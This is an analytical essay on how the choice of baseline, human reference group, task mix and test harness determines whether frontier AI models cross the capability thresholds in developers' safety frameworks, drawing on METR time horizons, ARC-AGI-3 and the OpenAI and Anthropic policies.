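# Baselines and reference distributions in AI capability and risk thresholds

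## How a baseline decides whether a threshold is met

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, known as safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable or dangerous enough. Many of the limits in these policies are comparative. For example, a model crosses one such limit if it gives a beginner significant help with making a weapon, and another if it doubles the pace of research. Neither limit has a definite meaning without a baseline to compare the model against, such as a person with a search engine, the tools of some earlier year, or a model that a rival already sells. With a different baseline, the same model with the same test results can fall on the other side of the limit.

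### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. In 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Some frameworks now also serve a legal purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a companion to its main policy, to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

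A threshold can be set on training compute, risk or capability. Training compute is the easiest to measure, and the EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. But compute tracks harm only loosely, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using it only as a first filter. A risk threshold directly limits the probability of harm of a given severity. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A capability threshold uses a model's ability to do something, such as give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and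 transmissible pathogen, as a stand-in for risk.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. This is because a company can test for an ability but has no accident record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. Koessler and colleagues accept this as practical for now, but they want companies to decide first how much risk is too much and then work out which abilities would take a model past that level. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that without that first step, a capability threshold captures whether harm is possible but neglects much of what determines how likely it is, such as who is trying to cause it.

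The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out an "if-then" sequence for when a model crosses a threshold. If tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability, the company must establish that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough before it deploys the model or trains it further. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

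OpenAI explained that conclusion in terms of ability alone, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI stated no baseline in that explanation, but "well-protected" depends on one because defences change from year to year. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is explicitly comparative. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so either wording may change.

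### The terms of the comparison

A baseline is a situation that someone chooses to compare a model with, while the counterfactual is what would have happened without the model. An evaluator can describe a baseline exactly and measure it with a comparison group, but can only estimate the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it. A baseline is useful for that estimate only to the extent that it resembles a world without the model.

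Koessler and colleagues borrow the "but for" test from law, under which a model causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. They treat this as the minimum that causation requires. Meta's February 2025 framework relies much more heavily on the same test. Under it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" (quoted by Williams and colleagues). Read literally, this keeps a model below the threshold whenever another model or tool could do the same job, however much help the model gives.

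Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than a comparison group does without it, much as a clinical trial compares patients on a drug with patients on a placebo. Absolute risk is the total probability or amount of harm, whoever contributes to it. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under a stated baseline.

Developers increasingly assess marginal risk, which Williams and colleagues think is generally sensible. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody has good evidence on their absolute probability, but a comparison can still be informative. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to more ordinary uses of AI. They propose comparing a new AI system with the process it will replace when nobody can establish the right answers for marking either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case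 Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through such a case, the evaluation of tenders, using 200 synthetic examples. Pairs of one AI system and one person had a rate of inconsistent decisions 0.2% lower than pairs of people, which the paper treats as evidence that the new arrangement is no worse. If each example counts once, 0.2% of 200 is less than half an example, so the result supports at most a claim of "no worse". Two evaluators can also be perfectly consistent while making the same mistakes. A marginal measure gives the difference between two systems, but doesn't show how good or bad they both are.

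Some critics reject the whole idea of marginal risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The objection is strong against baselines that include what other developers are doing, because each developer can then point to the rest. It is much weaker against a comparison with a search engine or a textbook. If a developer finds that a chatbot adds nothing to what a library already offers, it has learned something relevant about the chatbot without using anyone else's recklessness as an excuse.

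The last term, reference distribution, means the population of people, or the set of tasks and their weights, against which one reads a score. The Frontier Model Forum cites "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that Meta might treat as essential to a threat scenario, but the phrase is usable only once someone has specified which PhD holders and which biology. Older industries have had to make similar choices. Koessler and colleagues note that the individual risk threshold for US nuclear plants covers people living within 1 mile, while the societal threshold covers the population within 50 miles. They also describe how US rocket launch regulators replaced a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the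 stated limit more than tripled.

### Difference and ratio

Evaluators can state uplift as a difference in percentage points, p₁ − p₀, or as a multiple, p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the success rate of people who have the model and p₀ is the success rate under the baseline.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a certain laboratory task. In testing, 30% of novices with the new model complete the task, compared with 10% of novices with only old tools and 25% of novices with today's tools, including earlier AI models.

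| Baseline (hypothetical) | p₀ | p₁ | Difference | Ratio | "2x" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3x | met |
| Today's tools | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 1.2x | missed |

The model and its score are the same in both rows, but the developer is required to have the safeguards in only one of them. With p₁ at 30%, a 2x threshold is met only if p₀ is at most 15%. The move from old tools to today's tools had already multiplied the success rate by 2.5 and added 15 points, and the new model multiplies it by a further 1.2 and adds 5 points. To get the total increase over old tools, the ratios are multiplied (2.5 × 1.2 = 3) and the differences are added (15 + 5 = 20). Choosing the baseline therefore means deciding whether to hold the new model's developer responsible for the 15 points that earlier tools supplied.

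The ratio p₁/p₀ is awkward to use when the comparison group's success rate, p₀, is high or low. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1/p₀, and no model can reach 2x once more than half of the comparison group succeeds. If better tools raised the baseline past 50%, a 2x threshold would become impossible to meet just when the task had become easy. When success rates are low, one extra success can change the ratio a lot. With 20 people in each group and a 10% baseline, six successes against two give 3x, but one more success in the comparison group cuts that to 2x. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

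Koessler and colleagues recommend stating an increase in risk in absolute rather than relative terms. They note, for example, that a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark-attack deaths, because heart attacks kill far more people. "Absolute" here refers to the units, such as extra deaths or extra percentage points, not to the total risk. For dangers that existed before AI, they recommend stating marginal risk in absolute units.

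Such units can also be used to convert a success rate into an amount of harm. If 100 people a year attempted the laboratory task with ill intent, a difference of 20 points would mean 20 more successes, and a difference of 5 points would mean 5 more. This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If another 50 people try because of the new model, successes rise from 25 (25% of 100) to 45 (30% of 150), an increase of 20, although the success rate is only 5 points higher. This is one reason why capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues include the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors among the factors that matter besides a model's capabilities.

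A threshold expressed as a difference still depends on its baseline. The hypothetical model would exceed a 10-point limit when compared with old tools, but not when compared with today's. Differences and ratios can also give conflicting results. If p₀ were 18%, the model's 12-point increase would exceed a 10-point limit, but its ratio of about 1.7x would fall short of a 2x limit. The choice of baseline matters less only when a danger is wholly new, because p₀ is then near zero and the marginal risk is almost the same as the absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues count an AI system acting outside human control as a new danger, unlike cyberattacks, which happen anyway. Even for such a danger, the two risks stay close at least until other AI systems pose the same danger.

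### Baselines in use

Williams and colleagues describe several baselines that evaluators of frontier models can choose from. The most natural seems to be human performance on the same tasks. The meaning of this baseline depends almost entirely on which humans and tasks the evaluator picks.

Another baseline is the state of the world at an earlier date. OpenAI, for example, compares models with the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline in mid-2025 when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards.

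A developer can also compare a new model with one of its own earlier models. Tests on successive models are easy to run side by side, and the comparison isolates what the new release adds, but the developer must still choose which earlier model to use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison because OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking. OpenAI did make GPT-5.3 Codex, however, and the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking build on those for Codex. On cyber tasks, a comparison with Codex could well show a different gap than a comparison with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

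The remaining baseline is a competitor's model. In its 2025 framework, for instance, Microsoft considers the uplift a model provides over currently available tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Several developers go further and allow themselves to relax their safeguards in response to a rival's release.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

These baselines differ most in whether they move. A fixed baseline is tied to a stated date or dataset, while a rolling baseline, such as "currently available tools", changes as the world does. The Frontier Model Forum presents the choice as one between "static historical standards", which a developer sets at a point in time and never adjusts, and "marginal risk assessments", which consider what a model adds to what is already possible. These labels are a little misleading. As Williams and colleagues use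 the term, a comparison with the models of 2023 is also a marginal risk assessment, even though its baseline is fixed. A standard can also look static when it isn't, if a developer leaves the threshold's wording unchanged for years while the baseline moves.

The Forum sees consistency as the merit of a fixed baseline. Results from different years are comparable, and a model that crosses the threshold cannot fall back below it because other products have improved. Koessler and colleagues' argument about timing also supports a fixed baseline. They value thresholds partly because a company that decides in advance how much risk to accept finds it harder to talk itself into accepting more after seeing the results. They add that, for dangers AI makes worse, someone has to estimate the baseline risk before setting the threshold. A rolling baseline reopens that estimate with each new model, often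 after the model's test scores are in.

The Forum objects that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. The more interesting objection is that a fixed baseline can misstate a model's effect, because threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became cheaper and easier to use after 2021, novices would succeed more often today even without AI, and a comparison with 2021 would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the model.

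The best reason for a rolling baseline is that it shows a company deciding whether to release a model what that release would change. If equivalent help is already freely available, withholding the model may protect nobody. The Forum's main worry about rolling baselines is "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable against the baseline at the time, add up to a large one. It also notes that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody.

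Comparison with the current state of things can work as a safety rule in other fields. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new train or signalling system normally replaces an old one, so if each is at least as safe as its predecessor, total risk does not rise, and every improvement tightens the requirement for the next. But a new AI model usually joins the models already in circulation, so any risk it adds comes on top of theirs and is then included in the next developer's rolling baseline.

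*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which Williams and colleagues credit to Alaga and Chen, separates baselines somewhat differently. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invented case above, the old tools are the pre-AI baseline and today's tools are the post-AI baseline.

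The distinction between pre-AI and post-AI baselines overlaps with the one between fixed and rolling baselines, but they are not the same. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, compares the model's effect with what the company's researchers could do in 2024. That baseline is fixed, but it isn't pre-AI, because those researchers already had modern AI models to work with. Even a 2023 baseline is only loosely pre-AI, since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. "Post-AI" can also refer to several different baselines. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors, and whether it should count systems that competitors are expected to release. They are wary of counting expected systems, because each company could then justify reckless behavior by saying that the others were about to behave the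 same way.

A pre-AI baseline measures how much AI as a whole has changed people's abilities, and a post-AI baseline measures what one more model adds. Both are worth knowing, but the pre-AI baseline better suits a limit on total harm to society, since victims are no better off if the help came from several models rather than one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. It does not insist that they abandon post-AI comparisons. Its review of published policies found that developers were inconsistent in specifying a baseline at all, which can mislead readers. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of success with a new model, which is 1.2x the chance with today's tools and 3x the chance in 2023. The developer could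 truthfully report that the model does not double a novice's chances compared with today's tools, but if the report left out the baseline, a reader thinking of 2023 would wrongly rule out the 3x increase.

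## Which humans and which tasks: the reference behind capability scores

The choice of tasks matters beyond human baselines, because it affects every test score, whether or not the threshold mentions people.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 70% on a test of software tasks. Its new model completes 90% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones. The model scores 60% if the test contains equal numbers of each, but 78% if four in five tasks are short, which would require the safeguards. The score in percent is 30 + 60w, where w is the share of short tasks, so the model reaches the threshold once short tasks make up two-thirds of the test.

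The mix can also change which of two models looks more capable. Suppose a rival model completes 75% of the short tasks and 60% of the long ones. It beats the first model on the equal mix (67.5% against 60%) but loses to it on the 80/20 mix (72% against 78%). Neither mix is correct in itself, because the right one depends on what the threshold represents. If it stands in for a danger that takes days of sustained work, the rival is the more worrying model, and the 80/20 mix, which is mostly short tasks, wrongly ranks it lower. Long tasks also cost more to write, time and mark, so a test-maker with a limited budget will tend to include too few of them.

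### How METR turns human times into a time horizon

One way round the problem is to find the task length at which a model starts to fail, instead of averaging over tasks of different lengths. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has made this the best-known measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

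METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 ranged from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven were research problems of eight hours each. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. For the rest it used contractors with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the 97 mid-range tasks, the contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. METR discarded failed attempts and those in which people had used disallowed AI tools, then took the geometric mean of the remaining times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, METR's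 researchers estimated the time. For the research problems, METR fixed the time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every try as a pass or a failure. To these results it fitted a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights the tasks so that 16 variants of one puzzle count only as much as four unrelated tasks.

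The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, which the curve reaches at t = h / 4^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Since 59 is roughly four times 15, the model's β was close to 1, so doubling the length of a task roughly halved its odds of success. Its fitted chance of success on a two-hour task was about one in three.

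Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been almost exactly at a threshold of "can do one-hour tasks" if the threshold required 50% reliability, and far below it if it required 80%. The appropriate level depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily retry may be content with a model that fails more often than not, while 80% reliability is too low for an operation that a single mistake would ruin. Kwa and colleagues could not measure reliability of 95% or more with confidence, because that requires a very large, almost error-free set of tasks.

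METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, addresses two likely misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A somewhat different selection of two-hour tasks could therefore have given a quite different success rate.

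### Whose hours

METR's contractors were experts but didn't know the projects they worked on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

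At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. Both are "human experts", so a threshold that refers to expert performance without specifying which experts is ambiguous by a factor of five or more. The ratios come from only five issues, and the gap is probably smaller on the main set, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge. The contractors were also probably faster than the average software engineer, because Kwa and colleagues think they were much more skilled.

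Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the tasks of a minute or more succeeded, and METR used only those successes to calculate its times. METR also encouraged people to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. If slower people gave up more often, METR's times are too short for a typical professional, and so are the models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues say the effect of people giving up is unclear.

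### Revisions to the tasks and the arithmetic

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite with *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The estimates for models that had not changed then moved:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
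| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and about 61 times on the new one. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks and thinks they likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR considers the new suite better overall but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

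The suite is weakest on its longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) puts about 80% of such estimates within a factor of four of the true time, and about 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

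The same note explains a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Because a strong model passes most of the suite, a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If a developer had set a threshold in hours, the correction could have moved a model from just above it to just below it without any new tests or human times.

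Other defensible choices have effects at least as large. After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks whose details are public. It would exceed a hypothetical threshold of an eight-hour working day only on the full suite. Excluding public tasks would be a reasonable precaution, since a developer might have trained on them. But Anthropic told METR that it had not, and almost all of the difference came from a handful of research problems on which the model did unusually well. The full-suite figure therefore isn't obviously inflated, though the difference shows that a few tasks can determine the result.

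A model can get a shorter 50% horizon by doing better on short tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. But the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. In its note, METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, often a factor of two in either direction.

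The choice of period adds one more degree of freedom when METR turns individual horizons into a trend. In January 2026 it reported how long the leading horizon took to double, from three starting dates:

| Start of the period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

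The last column converts METR's doubling times into annual growth. All three rows accurately describe the same series, but the annual rate in the bottom row is nearly five times the rate in the top one. A long period averages over what may be different eras of AI development, while a short one contains few models, so one unusual release can more easily skew the result. Anyone who sets a threshold on the pace of progress therefore has to name a period as well as a rate. The agreement between the suites in the 2019 row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The correction in March lowered recent horizons more than older ones, so recalculated doubling times would probably be somewhat longer.

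By May 2026 the leading models had nearly reached the limit of what the suite could measure. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A developer that had promised to act at a horizon of 40 hours would have had no reliable way to tell whether its model had reached that point.

### Typical people and the best of ten

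METR measures models against professionals, while *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) measures them against the general public. It uses puzzle games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The paper reports that humans can solve 100% of the games and that the leading AI models of March 2026 scored below 1%.

That 100% means that at least two people finished each game on their first and only try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten per game, and dropped any game that fewer than two of them finished this way. Typical performance was far lower. Across the 25 games made public, 145 of 342 plays, or 42%, ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished one of these games, but only two of 14 finished another. The remaining games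 are harder for both people and AI, so the figure for the whole set is probably lower.

"Human level" on these games could therefore mean 100% if the reference is the best two of about ten people, or roughly 42% if it is one person chosen at random. It could also mean the score of a specialist with years of experience on such puzzles, but nobody knows that score because ARC Prize did not select people for experience or ability. A model that finished 60% of the games would score well above a typical visitor to the testing centre but well below the panel as a whole.

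The two human baselines also differ in recruitment, pay and the way they treat failure:

| | METR's time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Professionals, mostly contractors | Members of the public |
| Pay | Bonuses for finishing and for speed | A fee per 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved |
| Measure | Time taken | Number of actions |
| Human value | Geometric mean of successful attempts | Median among those who completed the level |

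Incentives probably matter here. METR measured time and paid its contractors to save it. ARC Prize measured actions but paid for games solved within a fixed session, which rewarded finishing quickly but not using fewer actions. The same people might have used fewer if they had lost money for each one. The comparison is even-handed, since the AI models were instructed only to win and had no reason to save actions either. But the human numbers show how people play when extra actions carry no penalty, not the best that people can do.

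ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. If the human number is 10 and the model takes 100 actions, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit a model can earn for using fewer actions than the human number.

At launch, the human value was the second-best player's result on each level. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize had left out the top player to exclude outliers. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap on efficiency from 100% to 115% of the human value. Its main reason was that results could depend on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. A reference based on a near-best player penalised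 everyone who chose wrong.

This is strictly a change of reference, because the score can change while the players and games stay the same. On a hypothetical level where the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person needed 14, the score of a model that took 20 would have risen from 25% to 49%. ARC Prize reported that the actual changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but AI scores were then so close to zero that almost any change of formula would have had little effect. The changes would have noticeably affected the score of a model halfway up the scale.

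The switch also changed less on the hardest levels than its description suggests. ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed a level, and picks the less efficient of the middle two when the number is even. If two or three people completed a level, the median player is the second-best player, so the baseline stays the same. The "median human" on such a level is still among the most successful fifth or quarter of those who tried.

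### A change in the test conditions

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores used the same set of games, human reference and scoring formula, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

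ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, and switching harnesses changed Astra's score more than going from no reasoning effort to the maximum. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

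Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, rather than 13 times. Sol would probably have scored higher under better conditions too. Less than six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described Sol's gains from retained reasoning and condensed histories.

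Both scores have legitimate uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The adapter's score seems more relevant to a capability threshold. According to TNW, any developer can use the features involved, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to choose the weaker set-up. If the hypothetical 70% threshold applied to this test, a developer could keep Astra below it by reporting only the Standard result.

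That argument has a limit, because a harness can also contain part of the solution. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains reflect human work on particular puzzles, and it originally ruled out any harness for official scores. The Provider Adapter is different because its features are general. ARC Prize now reports scores for both conditions and labels each.

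Test conditions also affect how fair the comparison with humans is. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. People remember their earlier moves without taking notes, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning is arguably closer to the human situation than one that doesn't. In a more elaborate set-up, Astra could also write and run code. ARC Prize warns against comparing results from that set-up with human results, because the people had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

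### Corrections that break the series

Some changes to a test are repairs. The tasks that METR removed or rewrote for Time Horizon 1.1 were generally confusing, had scoring errors, or let a model pass without doing the work. Keeping them would have preserved the comparison with earlier results, but it would also have kept the errors. Repairs still change the test, though, and a model can cross a threshold because of that change.

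The difficulty is worse when several changes happen at once. On the day ARC Prize changed its human reference and its cap, it also released new versions of some of the games, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents an AI agent for these games, gives the scores from the original release: 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's revised paper gives 0.40% for Gemini and 0.50% for Opus. Opus now ranks above Gemini, and we can't tell from the published figures whether this is due to the reference, the cap, the games or something else. *Workspace Optimization* handles the break by leaving agents tested on the older versions out of its main comparison.

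METR did more to separate the causes when it introduced its new suite. It was also changing its testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change. It then retested only 14 of the 33 models for which it had earlier estimates on the new suite. Some of the others were far from the frontier when they came out, some needed substantial changes to work with the new software, and some were no longer available.

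## Help with biological weapons, measured against the tools of 2021, 2023 or today

In thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons, the baseline is what a person can use without the model. For OpenAI, that means the tools available in 2021. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the baseline for one kind of weapon is the AI models of 2023, and the threshold for the other kind has no date. Amazon compares its models with existing tools, and Microsoft with currently available ones.

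| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices, with known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, with highly dangerous novel threats | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Best AI models as of 2023 |

The tools of 2021 and 2023 differ more than the two-year gap suggests, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later. A comparison with 2021 therefore counts all the help that today's chatbots give, while a comparison with the best models of 2023 leaves out whatever GPT-4 could already do.

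OpenAI measures help to novices against a baseline from a specific date but sets no such baseline for novel threats, while Anthropic does the reverse. OpenAI's choice is easier to defend. Some novices could have made progress on a known threat with a library and a search engine, so the amount of help depends heavily on the tools they already had, whereas the baseline for a wholly new threat is near zero in any year.

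But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows that a date can matter there too. A model crosses it if it lets a well-funded team do work that would "otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that footnote, the first available model that could replace the specialist could prevent any later model from crossing the threshold, because a team would no longer need to recruit one.

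### OpenAI's 2021 baseline and its exceptions

OpenAI also uses 2021 as a reference point when deciding which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example of existing tools. Even excluding frontier AI, the tools "currently" available differ more from those of 2021 each year.

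The framework that OpenAI published for regulators in May 2026 mixes the two kinds of baseline. It places a model in the lowest tier for biological and chemical risk if the model offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but it gives no date for that comparison. It places a model in the next tier if the model gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. If a search engine now answers technical questions about as well as a chatbot does, a model that adds little to it fits the lowest tier but could also fit the next one, because novices in 2021 had no comparable tool.

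A cautious evaluator would choose the higher tier. But the examples for that tier support choosing the lower one, since they include information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. As AI answers spread there, less information fits that description.

### Anthropic's wording from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic used to have a fairly complete baseline for novices. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required evaluators to compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using only "2023-level online resources". The attackers were assumed to have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison was hard to make in practice. It wanted to measure risk relative to 2023 to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

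Even this wording was unclear in places. GPT-4 was an online resource in 2023, so an evaluator could reasonably have included it in the baseline or left it out. Anthropic was also unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and relied on a confidential list of worrying capabilities that it planned to share with government AI institutes and other developers. In the main text, the threshold covered help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but in the appendix it covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped someone obtain or produce a weapon but not deploy it would have met only the appendix version.

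According to Anthropic's online version history (2026), version 2.1, released in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Version 2.2, two months later, changed only which insiders the company's security had to protect against.

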